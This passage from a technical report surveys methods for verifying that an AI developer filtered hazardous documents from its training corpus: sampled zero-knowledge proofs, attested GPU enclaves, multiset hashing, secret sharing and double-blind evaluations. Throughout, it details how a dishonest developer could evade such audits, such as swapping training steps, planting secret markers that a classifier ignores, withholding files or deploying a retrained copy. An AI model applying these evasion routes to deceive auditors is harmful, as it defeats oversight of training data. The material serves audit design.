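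If a GPU can prove a million equations per second, 1,024 GPUs would need about seven hours to prove one full step, at a cost of about $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps would still cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training run, so the auditor has to sample the steps as well.

### What the blueprint would cost

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the total overhead at 2% to 10% of the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Only part of this figure comes from measurements, and the total excludes the last row of the table.

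| Item | Share of a $100 million run | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training | 1.6% to 8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5% to 1.5% | Target for an optimised program; the existing one adds 1.6% to 3.3% |
| Storing the weights of the last 100 steps | under 0.1% | Estimated |
| Proofs for a mixed set of challenges | 0.33% | Estimated from the assumed proving speed |

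The mixed set consists of 10,000 challenges that each check a single operation, 500 that each check one layer in one direction, 100 that each check six consecutive layers, and ten that each check a full step. Together they would cost about $326,000. Full proofs of 500 to 1,000 random steps would cost between $7 million and $14 million.

Baker and colleagues' earlier estimate of a 500,000-fold overhead was for proving the entire training computation, whereas the 2% to 10% overhead is for preparing a run so that an auditor can sample it. Some of the gap comes from better engineering, such as checking results that the GPUs have already computed instead of repeating the computation inside the proof. Much of the rest comes from leaving most of the run unproved. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the guarantee as "detection-grade".

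### What the samples would catch

Suppose the hypothetical developer again wants to train on the specialist papers, which fill 49 of its 100,000 batches. If it runs 49 extra steps on the same cluster, the device on the cables will record 49 more rounds of communication than the developer declared, so the auditor can detect the discrepancy without a zero-knowledge proof.

The developer could instead replace 49 declared batches with the papers. If it hashes the substituted batches truthfully, the hashed inputs at those steps will not match any documents in the committed corpus. Each random check has a 0.049% chance of selecting one of those steps, so about 9,400 checks would find at least one with 99% probability. At $12 each, the price of the smallest challenges, these checks would cost about $113,000.

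A more careful developer would record the declared documents as the inputs and train on the papers anyway. The inputs would match the corpus, but the recorded weights would not follow from them. To find the mismatch, the auditor has to select one of the 49 steps and check the right calculation within it. Fully proving 1,000 random steps would cost $14 million and catch the developer 39% of the time, while the ten full proofs in the cheaper set would do so about 0.5% of the time.

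The swap that defeats random replays, in which one recorded step hides training done elsewhere, also works here if the other cluster has no monitoring device. Only a challenge to that step can reveal the swap, and 1,000 full proofs would include it 1% of the time, the same probability that Liu and Sharma's system achieves by replaying 1% of steps. Unlike that system, the proofs don't require the auditor to rely on software running on the developer's machine or look at the developer's data. As with replays, the developer could record the size of every weight change and always prove the largest ones, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design doesn't include this.

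To prove a training step, the developer also needs the weights from that step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues budget for storing the weights of only the last 100 steps, which already takes 81 terabytes. If the auditor reveals its seed at the end of the run, the developer will have deleted the weights for almost all the selected steps and will need to recreate them from earlier checkpoints. To avoid this, the auditor has to divide the run into short windows, each with its own seed, and collect the proofs before the developer deletes the weights. If the developer can't prove a selected step, the auditor has to count it as a failure. If the auditor drew another step instead, the developer could avoid proving any step by claiming to have lost its weights.

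### What nobody has built

The blueprint covers dense models, which use every weight to process every token. Many leading models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, use a mixture of experts, in which a small network sends each token to a few of many specialised parts, called experts. The calculations in such a model depend on the text, so the specification cannot list them in advance. The developer would also have to commit to which experts handled each token and prove that the choice was correct.

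Reinforcement learning raises another difficulty, because the proof would also have to show that the committed model produced the text used to train it. This gap is less serious for a pretraining filter, which is applied earlier, but a developer could still introduce undeclared data during reinforcement learning. The current design also does not cover training runs spread over several data centres.

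The network anchor needs an open, verified device that can hash traffic at 400 gigabits per second or more, and nobody has built one. Nvidia's communication software also has no stable public format, so an auditor cannot yet tell which bytes on the cable correspond to which numbers in the record. The device would also miss traffic between GPUs inside the same server, where many large runs exchange partial results for every layer.

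Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider backpropagation, the calculation of gradients in the backward pass, the riskiest part of the plan. They write that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of it for a model with a million or more weights. Taken literally, this claim conflicts with Kaizen's results on a classifier with ten million weights. They set a narrower milestone of proving backpropagation for a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with at least a million weights and gradients that match the GPU's bit for bit. A million-weight model is about 400,000 times smaller than the one in their cost estimates. They expect to have to redesign the protocol if the attempt hits a fundamental obstacle.

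## Filtering and training inside attested hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor check a computation without trusting the developer's machines, but proving every step of a large training run would take many times as much computation as the run itself. Special processors can provide evidence with less computation. The developer runs its filter and training program inside a protected part of the chip, and the chip signs a statement containing hashes of the code it ran, the input data and the output data. The auditor then only has to check signatures and compare hashes. This evidence is reliable only if the chip is secure, and the chip is usually in the developer's own building, where the developer could tamper with it.

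### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the processor encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them, so the data stay protected even if an attacker controls the operating system. Intel's SGX, an older TEE, protects a single program in an area called an enclave. Newer TEEs, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so ordinary software can run inside unchanged. Engineers often call both types enclaves.

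Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which software runs inside. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe how it works on TDX:

1. When the machine starts the protected virtual machine, Intel's firmware hashes the software image it loads. This hash is the measurement, and changing one line of the code changes it.
2. The program inside can add values of its own, such as the hash of a file it has just written. It also adds a challenge, which is a random number or a timestamp that shows the report is not an old one.
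3. The processor puts the measurement and the added values into a report and tags the report with a secret key that software cannot read.
4. A small enclave written by Intel checks the tag and signs the report with a key that traces back to Intel's certificates.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the challenge, then compares the measurement with the one it expects.

The expected measurement is a hash of the program's code, so the verifier must either have the code and compute the hash itself or rely on someone it trusts who has done so. The verifier also has to read the code, because if the filter contains a line that skips every PDF, the processor will run that line and sign the result. A developer that wants to keep its filter's rules secret therefore needs a further arrangement.

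Nvidia's recent GPUs can join the protected area. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on keys and encrypt the traffic between them, and the GPU signs a description of its own firmware and settings. Chantasantitam and colleagues include this description in the attestation report, so a verifier would notice if the developer had used an ordinary GPU.

Software engineers also use "attestation" for something weaker. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed records of a model's datasets, training scripts and settings, each tied to the hash of the finished model. A user can confirm that the records belong to the file they downloaded. But the signature only identifies who made the claims, so a developer that enters the hash of the wrong dataset still gets a valid signature.

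### An attested filter

The hypothetical developer could prove its filtering with two signed statements, one from an enclave that filters and one from an enclave that trains.

The first enclave receives the raw corpus and its Merkle root. It checks each document against the root as it reads, runs the filter, builds a new Merkle tree from the documents that pass, and signs a statement containing the raw root, the hash of the filter code and the root of the filtered corpus. The code hash has to cover the whole declared filter, not just the program. The second enclave reads the filtered corpus, checks it against the root in the first statement, and trains the model. It then signs the filtered corpus's root, the hash of the training code and settings, and the hash of the final weights.

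| Signed statement | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Filter enclave | Claim 1, that the filter processed every document of the raw corpus, and claim 2, that its output is the committed corpus |
| Training enclave | Claim 3, that the run used that corpus and nothing else, and the part of claim 4 that ties a set of weights to the run |
| Neither | Claim 5, that the filter removes what it is meant to remove |

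The first signature supports claim 1 only if the code does not sign when a document is missing. An enclave has no disk of its own and depends on the machine around it to deliver the files, so the developer could withhold some. The filter program should count through all 400 million leaves and stop if one does not arrive. Even then, the signature covers only the documents under the raw root, not any folder the developer left out of it.

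The second signature would close a gap left by random replays, which can miss a developer who trains on another cluster and swaps in the resulting weights at a single recorded step. Attested training code reads only the committed corpus and cannot load outside weights, so the swap fails no matter how few steps it takes. Long runs often crash, so the code also has to restart from checkpoints, which the enclave saves to ordinary disks. The enclave must keep a hash of each checkpoint and restart only from one that matches. Otherwise the developer could stage a crash and supply different weights.

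As with proof-of-learning, a run that starts from an existing model also needs a separate signed statement for that model's weights.

Neither signature stops the developer from serving a different model, so someone also has to attest the model that answers users. The signatures also don't show that the filter works. For example, *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) can attest that a developer ran a privacy-protecting training method, but not that the developer implemented it correctly.

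### Why a signature at start-up is not enough

An ordinary attestation report describes an enclave at the moment it starts. Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2024) point out in *VerifiableFL* that the data may not have arrived by then, so the report typically contains a hash of the program but not of the dataset. The hypothetical developer could start the approved training program, obtain a valid signature, and then feed the program the raw corpus instead of the filtered one. The measurement would still match what the verifier expects, because the program is the right one. An auditor would have to repeat the training to learn which data had produced the model.

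Guo and colleagues work on federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model on their own data and send only weight updates to a central party. A participant might skip the step that removes personal information without anyone else seeing it. To address this, they have the enclave sign a new record each time it transforms data, containing hashes of the input, the code and the output.

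The auditor links two records whenever the output hash of one matches an input hash of the other. The links form a graph from the final model back to the original datasets. If someone alters a file between two steps, the hashes no longer match and the graph has a gap. If someone skips a step, the remaining hashes still match, but the graph is missing that step. The auditor also checks each code hash against a list of approved programs.

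An auditor can check whether a model trained on filtered data without seeing the text. The auditor compares the hash of the dataset that the training program read with the hashes of the filter program's outputs. If none match, the model trained on something that the filter did not produce.

Guo and colleagues tested filtering inside attested hardware with a small classifier that finds toxic or abusive text. Four participants each held a share of a Wikipedia dataset with just over 100 million tokens. Filtering took 257 seconds per participant, a 2% overhead on training GPT-2 with the filtered data. Without the filter, the system reduced training speed by less than 12% compared with unprotected machines, across six small models. An ordinary four-core machine took 19 seconds to verify the signatures and build the graph from the records of a simulated run with 100 participants and 1,000 rounds.

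That makes it a real attested filter, but on a small scale. The dataset was about 0.02% the size of the hypothetical developer's corpus, and each participant trained on a single GPU.

### Corpora that do not fit in protected memory

A program can hash a small dataset once and keep it in protected memory, where the developer can't change it. A pretraining corpus is too big for this. 500 billion tokens of text take up about two terabytes, while Chantasantitam and colleagues' virtual machine had 128 gigabytes of memory. The program has to read the corpus from an ordinary disk, which the developer controls, so the developer could let it hash a clean file and then replace that file before training starts.

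Guo and colleagues prevent this by having the program check each block of the disk against a Merkle root as it reads. In their test the check reduced reading speed by 62%, although reading is usually a minor part of training. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead hash each record as the training program uses it. Training programs read records in random order, which would change the result of an ordinary running hash, so the team uses a multiset hash, which gives the same result in any order.

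The program converts each record to a number, multiplies the numbers together, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime. Suppose the prime is 11 and three records become 3, 5 and 7. Their product is 105, which leaves a remainder of 6. Reading them in the order 7, 3, 5 also gives 6. If the developer replaces the second record with one that becomes 4, the product is 84 and the remainder is 7, so the verifier can detect the change. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime, which makes it impractical to find a different set of records with the same remainder. The program also hashes each record together with its position, so the developer can't supply record 40 when the program asks for record 12.

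The method requires the program to read every record exactly once. For runs that use only part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, which takes more work per record. A developer that has already published a Merkle root would also need a signed statement that the root and the multiset hash were computed from the same data, and their system can produce one.

They measured the extra time that hashing and signing took on a machine with one H100 GPU:

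| Task | Data in protected memory | Data read from disk |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing text for training | 0.44% | 38% |
| Training GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 0.014% | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning three models with 4 to 8 billion weights | 0.1% to 0.2% | 1.4% to 2.3% |

The percentages in the last column vary mainly because the tasks differ in length. The multiset hash takes about 2.5 milliseconds per record regardless of the task. That is a large addition to preparing a record for training, which takes only about four milliseconds, but a small one to a training step, which takes more than ten times as long.

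The 38% is less of a problem for a filter than it seems. Hashing 400 million documents at 2.5 milliseconds each would take about 280 hours on one processor core, or less than three hours on 100 cores. The cost of that computation is negligible compared with the $830,000 that the filter itself might cost.

### Attested training runs so far

Duddu and colleagues' Laminator trains a model entirely inside an SGX enclave and signs the hashes of the model, its architecture, the dataset and the settings. Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to the running time, and 0.01% or less with the two larger datasets. The baseline was the same job in the same kind of enclave, so these figures leave out any slowdown from the enclave itself.

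That overhead is high because SGX runs on ordinary processors, not GPUs. The largest model in the tests had 14.7 million weights, and a text classifier with two million weights took 59 hours to train on 37,500 film reviews. Laminator could not train a modern language model, but it has a useful rule that each verifier keeps a list of approved enclave measurements and the statements each enclave may make. Without such a list, a developer could write a program that signs any hash it receives, run it in a genuine enclave, and get a genuine signature.

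Chantasantitam and colleagues extended the approach to GPUs. They modelled their protocol in Tamarin, a program that searches for ways to break security protocols, and confirmed that an attacker who controls the rest of the machine could not forge a statement, assuming the chips work as their makers promise. Like Laminator's, their percentages exclude the overhead of the protected hardware itself. They leave training across several machines to future work.

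The Future of Life Institute and the security company Mithril built AICert, a proof of concept that uses Trusted Platform Modules, security chips on the motherboards of most servers. As the machine starts, the module stores hashes of the firmware and the main system files, so altering any of them changes the hashes. AICert then ties these hashes to the training code, the data and the resulting weights. A Trusted Platform Module doesn't encrypt the machine's memory, so it protects a running program less well than an enclave does.

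The version of AICert released in July 2024 worked only for fine-tuning, on machines rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud and with data anyone could download. No outside party had audited it. In August 2025 it was still in development, and RAND advised against using it in production. Even a finished version that covered only fine-tuning would provide little evidence about a pretraining filter.

Developers whose GPUs have no protected mode could combine a small enclave with random checks. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), an enclave on the ordinary processor holds the weights and updates them, while an unprotected GPU does the heavy work of computing gradients. The enclave then recomputes a random sample of the GPU's results. The design is meant for differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that the model reveals little about any one record. Used to audit training data,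 it would resemble Liu and Sharma's system with the attestor in a hardware enclave instead of an obfuscated program. Like other random replays, it would usually miss a developer that corrupts only one step.

### What protected GPUs cost

Large models train on many GPUs at once. In the simplest arrangement, each GPU processes different documents, and after each step the GPUs add up their gradients by passing pieces around a ring. Four GPUs need 6 rounds of messages, and eight need 14. The wires between the GPUs lie outside the protected area, so the sending GPU has to encrypt each message, and the receiving GPU has to decrypt it and check that nobody has altered it.

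Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that a training step on four protected GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average as without protection, and 41.6 times as long for the largest version of GPT-2. Much of the delay came from sending many small messages, each encrypted and checked separately. Grouping the gradients into fewer, larger messages cut that model's slowdown to a factor of three.

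Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report a far smaller penalty. They ran the same jobs on the same server with and without protection. Protection added 10% to 13% overhead when training models of roughly 40 billion weights on eight B200 GPUs. They attribute all of this overhead to encrypted traffic between GPUs, since the calculations on each chip ran at practically full speed. The two studies used different models and software, so the difference between their results does not measure how much the chips improved. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and their study assumes the hardware is secure.

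Protection overhead of 10% to 13% would add roughly $10 million to $13 million to the hypothetical $100 million run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect their sampled proofs to cost 2% to 10%. Attesting the run would cost somewhat more but would cover every step instead of a sample.

Protecting the filter would cost much less. Asad and Grunseid found that protection adds 1% to 3% to the cost of running a finished model when engineers configure the software well, and 30% to 40% with standard software. A small filter classifier fits on one GPU and sends nothing to other GPUs, so its added cost is probably near the low end. Even at 40%, protection would add only $332,000 to the filter's $830,000 cost.

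Nvidia has since extended protection from a single server to a full rack. Its Vera Rubin NVL72 joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one protected domain, and VentureBeat describes it as the first platform to protect CPUs, GPUs and the links between them across a whole rack. Nvidia announced it in January 2026 and now lists it as in full production. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises "up to 98%" of the speed of unprotected systems. That figure is the manufacturer's best case for AI work in general, and does not show how much a training run would slow down.

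No published measurement appears to cover protected training at frontier scale. A run on 10,000 GPUs would fill about 139 such racks, which would also have to exchange gradients with each other. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation takes or the traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently. The verifier would also have to establish that separate statements from every rack belong to one run. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine could hash its own share of the data and the verifier could multiply the hashes together, but they leave open what happens if a machine is compromised.

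### Whom the verifier has to trust

The verifier has to trust the chipmaker, because Intel, AMD or Nvidia certifies the keys that sign the attestation reports. Anyone who obtained a certified key, through a leak or a government order to the company, could sign a report of a filter run that never took place. Two states checking each other's compliance with a treaty may struggle to find a chipmaker that both accept.

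The verifier must also trust the firmware, because it computes the measurements. A flaw in Intel's module or in the GPU's firmware could let altered code pass as approved code, so a verifier should refuse reports from versions with known faults. A protected virtual machine also contains an operating system, drivers and machine-learning libraries, all of which the verifier must inspect or trust. Guo and colleagues reduce the amount of code to inspect or trust by running only the steps that transform data inside enclaves and keeping the coordinating software outside.

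The hardest problem is physical control of the machines. A typical customer for this technology rents machines and wants to hide its data from the cloud company that runs them. An auditor of a filter wants protection from the developer, which may own the machines and can work on them unobserved for months. Researchers have published physical attacks on hardware of this kind. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their analysis, and Guo and colleagues assume that nobody will mount advanced ones because they require too much money and expertise. This may be reasonable for a hospital in a federated project, but it is a poor assumption about a state that would spend $100 million on a forged record.

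Part of the difficulty comes from requiring the hardware to keep data secret when a filter audit doesn't need that. The developer can already read its own corpus and weights, so only the signing key has to stay secret. On SGX, that key is in enclave memory, so techniques that leak an enclave's data can also expose the key and allow forgery. Guo and colleagues propose an "exclave", which guarantees that nobody has altered a computation but does not hide it, and which keeps the signing key in a separate security processor. It would need small changes to AMD's firmware that only AMD can make. Their prototype imitates the design with existing features and gives a slightly weaker guarantee.

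With random checks, a verifier can calculate the chance that cheating goes undetected. It can't do this for hardware attestation if a signing key is stolen, because every statement signed with that key will pass. Hardware evidence therefore suits developers that make honest mistakes, and probably those that would cheat only if it were easy, but it needs support from other sources against a determined state.

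One safeguard is to filter the corpus on rented cloud servers, as in the AICert demonstration, because the developer would then need the cloud company's help to tamper with the hardware.

The auditor can also test the filter statement without relying on the chip, by checking random documents against the two roots that the enclave signed. Testing the training statement independently takes more computation, because it requires replaying parts of the run or proving them cryptographically.

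## Proving a filter was applied while corpus and criteria stay secret

An auditor must read the filter's code to rely on an attested filter, or read part of the corpus to check it by sampling. A developer may not want to allow either, because the corpus is a trade secret and the filter would help people find the material it removes. A blocklist like O'Brien and colleagues' would give a novice 6,178 useful search terms, and anyone could run a published classifier over a web archive and read the highest-scoring documents.

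A dishonest developer can give the same reasons for secrecy. Its filter could have an empty blocklist, and no one could tell from the published hash.

Auditors have secrets too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) uses the term "mutual privacy problem" for cases where each side needs information the other wants to keep private. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that a test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain such knowledge. A developer that has seen the tests can also prepare for those particular questions and pass without doing what the rule intends.

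### Coverage and the flagged share

"We applied the filter" can mean that the filter processed every document in the raw corpus (coverage), or that it would flag very few documents in the corpus the developer committed to for training. The flagged share depends only on the committed corpus, so an auditor can check it without relying on the developer's account of the raw data. If the developer left a folder of scientific PDFs out of the raw corpus and added it after filtering, a coverage proof would miss the folder, but its documents would raise the flagged share.

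Auditors estimate the share of flagged documents from a sample, so they cannot rule out a few hundred bad ones. A proof that the filter ran on every document has no sampling error, as long as the developer declared all its raw data and added nothing afterwards.

### Running the classifier inside the proof

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues let a developer publish claims about a run before it starts and prove later that the run kept to them. Most of these claims concern quantities such as total computation, but a claim can also concern the data. For example, the developer might claim that a particular classifier flags less than 1% of the committed corpus. The proof would go as follows:

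1. The developer publishes the claim and the Merkle root of the corpus.
2. The auditor picks random positions in the corpus.
3. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the documents at those positions belong under the root, and runs the classifier on them inside the proof.
4. The auditor learns how many documents the classifier flagged and calculates a limit on the flagged share of the whole corpus.

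The auditor never sees the documents, but the classifier in this design is public, which reveals the filtering criteria.

Claims about data need denser sampling than claims about computation, because hazardous documents in the committed corpus change neither the model's shape nor the number of training steps. A model larger than the developer declared has weights of the wrong shape, and extra training steps show up in the network traffic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proofs costing $15,000 to $25,000 would be enough to enforce a limit on computation.

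For the calculation in step 4, they suggest Hoeffding's inequality. If an auditor checks *k* random documents, the true flagged share exceeds the share in the sample by more than a margin *ε* with probability at most e^(−2*kε*²). To keep that probability below *δ*, the auditor needs

*k* = ln(1/*δ*) / (2*ε*²).

With *δ* at one in a million, ln(1/*δ*) is 13.8, so a margin of 1% requires a sample of 13.8 / 0.0002, or about 69,000 documents. If the classifier flags 0.5% of them, the auditor can conclude that it would flag less than 1.5% of the corpus.

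Because the formula squares the margin, a margin 100 times smaller takes 10,000 times as many documents. A margin of 0.01% would take 691 million, more than the 400 million in the hypothetical corpus. Hoeffding's inequality requires this many samples because it holds for any flagged share, including shares near 50%, where samples vary most. After honest filtering the flagged share should be close to zero, so the auditor can instead use the formula for random audits, which requires far fewer samples if the classifier flags none of them.

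| Limit to establish, with a one-in-a-million chance of error | Samples by Hoeffding's inequality | Samples if the classifier flags none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69,000 | 1,400 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 million | 14,000 |
| 0.01% | 691 million | 138,000 |

Because classifier scores can shift slightly between machines, the auditor can decide in advance to tolerate a few flagged documents. A sample of about 254,000 documents with at most five flagged also establishes the 0.01% limit.

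These sample sizes suit a classifier that the developer used as its filter. An independent classifier makes its own mistakes, which can hide the documents the auditor is looking for. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless documents, the 24,453 specialist papers would raise the flagged share from 0.5% to about 0.506%. To detect this increase, the auditor would have to know the classifier's error rate on this corpus to within a few thousandths of a percentage point.

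### What the proofs would cost

Liang and colleagues put the proving time for a language model with 125 million weights at about 16 seconds per 512-token passage. Documents in the hypothetical corpus average 1,250 tokens, or three passages, so proving the output of a similarly small classifier would take roughly 50 seconds per document. The real figure could be quite different, because the published times are partly estimates and the auditor supplies the text in their system, whereas a proof about a private corpus has to hide it.

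At 50 seconds per document, one GPU would take 64 hours to prove the classifier's result on 4,605 documents. The 138,000 documents needed for the 0.01% limit would take 80 days on one GPU or less than a day on 100. Either way, the cost would be about $3,800 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume.

Proving the result for all 400 million documents would take one GPU about 630 years and cost about $11 million, 13 times the cost of running the filter. With a two-stage filter, only the roughly 34 million documents that the blocklist flags go to the classifier, which reduces the cost of the classifier proofs to about $1 million. The developer would also have to prove the blocklist search on every document, which the published timings don't cover.

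Because these proofs use whole numbers, a classifier inside the proof gives slightly different scores from the same classifier on a GPU. The developer can avoid the mismatch by filtering the corpus with the whole-number version.

An auditor could also sample documents to check whether the filter covered the whole corpus, as in an audit of the raw and filtered corpora, but the developer would prove each result in zero knowledge instead of revealing the document. A small random sample would probably miss a small batch that was never filtered.

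An attested enclave would process every document for at most $332,000 on top of the filter's normal cost, about a thirtieth of the price of the full proof, but the auditor would have to trust the chip. The enclave can keep the criteria secret as well as the corpus. A public program would load an encrypted blocklist and encrypted classifier weights, and the signed statement would include their hashes. The auditor could read the program and confirm that it applies the blocklist and classifier to every document, but would not know whether they remove anything.

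### Testing a secret filter with hidden documents

An auditor can learn what a secret filter does by testing it on documents. The developer first commits to the blocklist, the classifier's weights and the threshold. The auditor then sends documents that the filter ought to flag, mixed with harmless ones, and the developer proves which of them the committed filter flags. Liang and colleagues also put the commitment before the test when they evaluate language models. They don't apply this method to filters, but it should work for them too, and their system already suits secret weights and text that the auditor knows. At 50 seconds each, proofs for 500 documents would take about seven hours.

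An empty filter would fail on the first hazardous document. A filter that recognises only half of such documents would have about one chance in 1,000 of flagging ten in a row. A filter that flags everything would pass the test, but it would also flag the whole committed corpus, so the developer could not prove a low flagged share. The auditor therefore needs proofs of both the test result and the flagged share, and both must contain the same hash of the filter. Otherwise the developer could pass the test with a good filter and prove a low flagged share with an empty one.

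A filter with hidden exceptions could still pass both. To keep the 24,453 specialist papers, the developer could add a rule that lets through any document whose hash is on a list. The list would be about 780 kilobytes, much smaller than the classifier's weights. The auditor can rule this out by requiring the program to be public, with only the terms and weights secret. But the developer could then train the classifier to give a low score to any text that contains a secret marker, such as an odd phrase, and insert the marker into the papers. The auditor's test documents would not contain the marker, so the filter would flag them all. To catch this, the auditor has to examine the corpus with its own classifier.

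The test results can also reveal the filter's criteria. Suppose the filter flags any document with two blocklisted terms. An auditor who knows one blocklisted term and gets a verdict on every document could pair it with one new word at a time and recover the whole list. The developer would therefore want to prove only totals, such as 487 flagged out of 500, and limit the number of rounds. The auditor would need new test documents for each audit, because the developer would have seen the old ones.

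### Proving the make-up of a private dataset

Regulators may want to know other things about private training data, such as whether it represents the population. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das et al., 2023) studies how a developer could prove properties such as the share of training records that describe women, without revealing the records. The share of hazardous documents is the same kind of property.

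In the first method, the verifier looks for traces of the data in the finished model. It trains many small models on its own data with different shares of women, then trains a classifier to recognise the share from the weights in a model's first layer. On census data, with the threshold set to wrongly accept 5% of models, the test accepted all the honest models trained on data with no women and 13% of models trained on data that was about half women.

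This test worked best when the share was close to zero, which is where a filter is supposed to bring it. But the experiment tested no shares between 0% and 10%, and 24,453 papers are 0.006% of the hypothetical corpus. A dishonest developer could also cheat on the test by making tiny changes to the model's first layer. On a dataset of scientific citations, every altered model passed. After the verifier included altered models in its classifier's training, none passed on that dataset, but up to 35% still passed on the census data.

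The second method uses secret sharing. The developer splits every number into two random-looking parts and sends one to each of two independent servers. To share the number 7, it could send 58 to one server and 49 to the other. These add up to 107, and keeping only the last two digits gives 7. Neither server can tell from its own part that the number is 7, but if each adds up the parts it holds, the two sums together give the total for the whole dataset. Counting the women took only about 0.01 gigabytes of traffic. But to show that the model came from the same data, the servers also had to train it together on the shared numbers. This took 18 to 35 minutes and 229 to 1,438 gigabytes of traffic, even though the networks were tiny.

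Duddu and colleagues recommend starting with the test on the weights and using secret sharing as a backup, for instance when a developer appeals a rejection. Counting would be harder for a filter than in their experiments, because a census record includes the person's sex but a web page has no label for whether it is hazardous. The servers would therefore have to run the classifier on the secret-shared text. They would also have to keep their parts of the data separate, because two servers that pooled their parts could read the whole corpus.

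### Comparing a corpus with a secret list

A government agency might want to know whether a private corpus contains any hazardous documents from a list it can't publish. In *PoT*, Sun and Zhang (2023) proposed that a government check a developer's dataset and training once and endorse them. Copyright owners could then ask whether the dataset contains their work, and would learn nothing else about it. Sun and Zhang also proposed a zero-knowledge proof that the developer had cleaned the dataset with a declared method, which is close to a proof of filtering. They tested only the dataset lookups, on 50,000 small images. Verifying that 1,000 other images were absent took 53 milliseconds with SHA-256.

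*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) considers a case where the party requesting proof also has private data. A bank suspects that a financial technology company trained a model on stolen customer records. To prove it, the bank would normally have to hand over the records, which might break European privacy law. In Sharma's protocol, the bank publishes a commitment to its records, and the company publishes a commitment to its training data before training and a proof afterwards. An auditor can use these to check that the training was correct and identify which training records are also in the bank's set, without seeing the records themselves.

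The comparison takes 4.5 milliseconds and produces 20 kilobytes of proofs per training record, regardless of dataset size. If an agency with a secret list replaced the bank, comparing 400 million documents would take about 500 hours on one machine and produce eight terabytes of proofs. Like a Merkle absence proof, the comparison would presumably find only exact copies.

The training half of the protocol covers only linear and logistic regression, so a language model would need some other proof of what it was trained on. The protocol also relies on two different commitments to the training data, one for the training proof and one for the comparison, and nothing yet proves that both refer to the same data. A dishonest developer could therefore train on the stolen records and submit a harmless dataset for comparison. Sharma calls closing this gap the highest priority for future work.

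### Code that both sides inspect

The remaining option is for the auditor to run its own secret test on the developer's secret corpus. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial of the arrangement this requires, run by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic provided a model, and the institute provided evaluation code and a dataset of questions and answers about biology. Anthropic could read the code but not the questions, and the institute could not see the model's weights. Both had to approve the code, which then ran in an enclave that issued certificates showing it had run only that code. The evaluation took less than two hours.

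OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small-scale test in which Anthropic supplied an open-source model in place of its own. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports the first live use of the approach with a company's proprietary model and a closed benchmark. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute and MLCommons, an industry group that produces benchmarks, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private prompts, as did Singapore's AI safety institute. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the evaluators could not see the model's weights and the company could not see the prompts. However, the enclave ran in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators relied on the chip to protect their prompts from a company with physical access to that chip.

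These trials tested models rather than training data. EleutherAI's *third party evals* describes something closer to a filter audit, a demonstration with OpenMined in which outside evaluators queried a non-public training dataset. For a filter audit, the enclave would check the committed corpus against its root, run the auditor's classifier on every document and release only the number flagged. A secret marker in the text would not help the developer, because the auditor's classifier was never trained to respond to it.

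A count of zero would show only that one classifier flagged nothing in one committed corpus. Harack therefore goes too far in writing that developers could use such technology to credibly show that their training data contains no dangerous knowledge.

The developer also takes a risk by letting an auditor run a secret classifier on its corpus. The classifier might detect articles from a particular newspaper instead of virology, and the count would then reveal whether the developer had used them. The developer could protect itself in the same way as the auditor of a secret filter. The auditor would commit to its classifier, and the developer would test it on newspaper articles, virology abstracts and other documents of its choice before allowing it to run on the corpus.

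Harack thinks this kind of hardware is probably good enough for commercial models, but that it might be foolhardy to rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. For such cases he suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The developer would commit to its data during the original computation and later bring the data to the centre, which would check that they match the commitments and then run the tests.

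Filtering suits this arrangement because it is a small job compared with training. The hypothetical corpus fits on a single disk, and rerunning the whole filter costs about $830,000, so the centre could check every document instead of a sample. Harack expects a more complete verification system to take a few years of research, engineering and policy work.

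## Linking the deployed model to the attested run

A developer could prove every step of a clean training run and then give users a different model, and the proofs about the clean run would still be valid. Instead of paying for a second full run, the hypothetical developer could copy the final weights from its attested run on 500 billion filtered tokens and train the copy on the 24,453 specialist papers that the filter had removed. One pass through the papers' 245 million tokens would cost about $49,000 at the same price per token.

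An outsider therefore needs evidence for claim 4, that the model in use comes from the attested run. That evidence is easiest to get when the developer releases the weights.

### Matching a released file to the run

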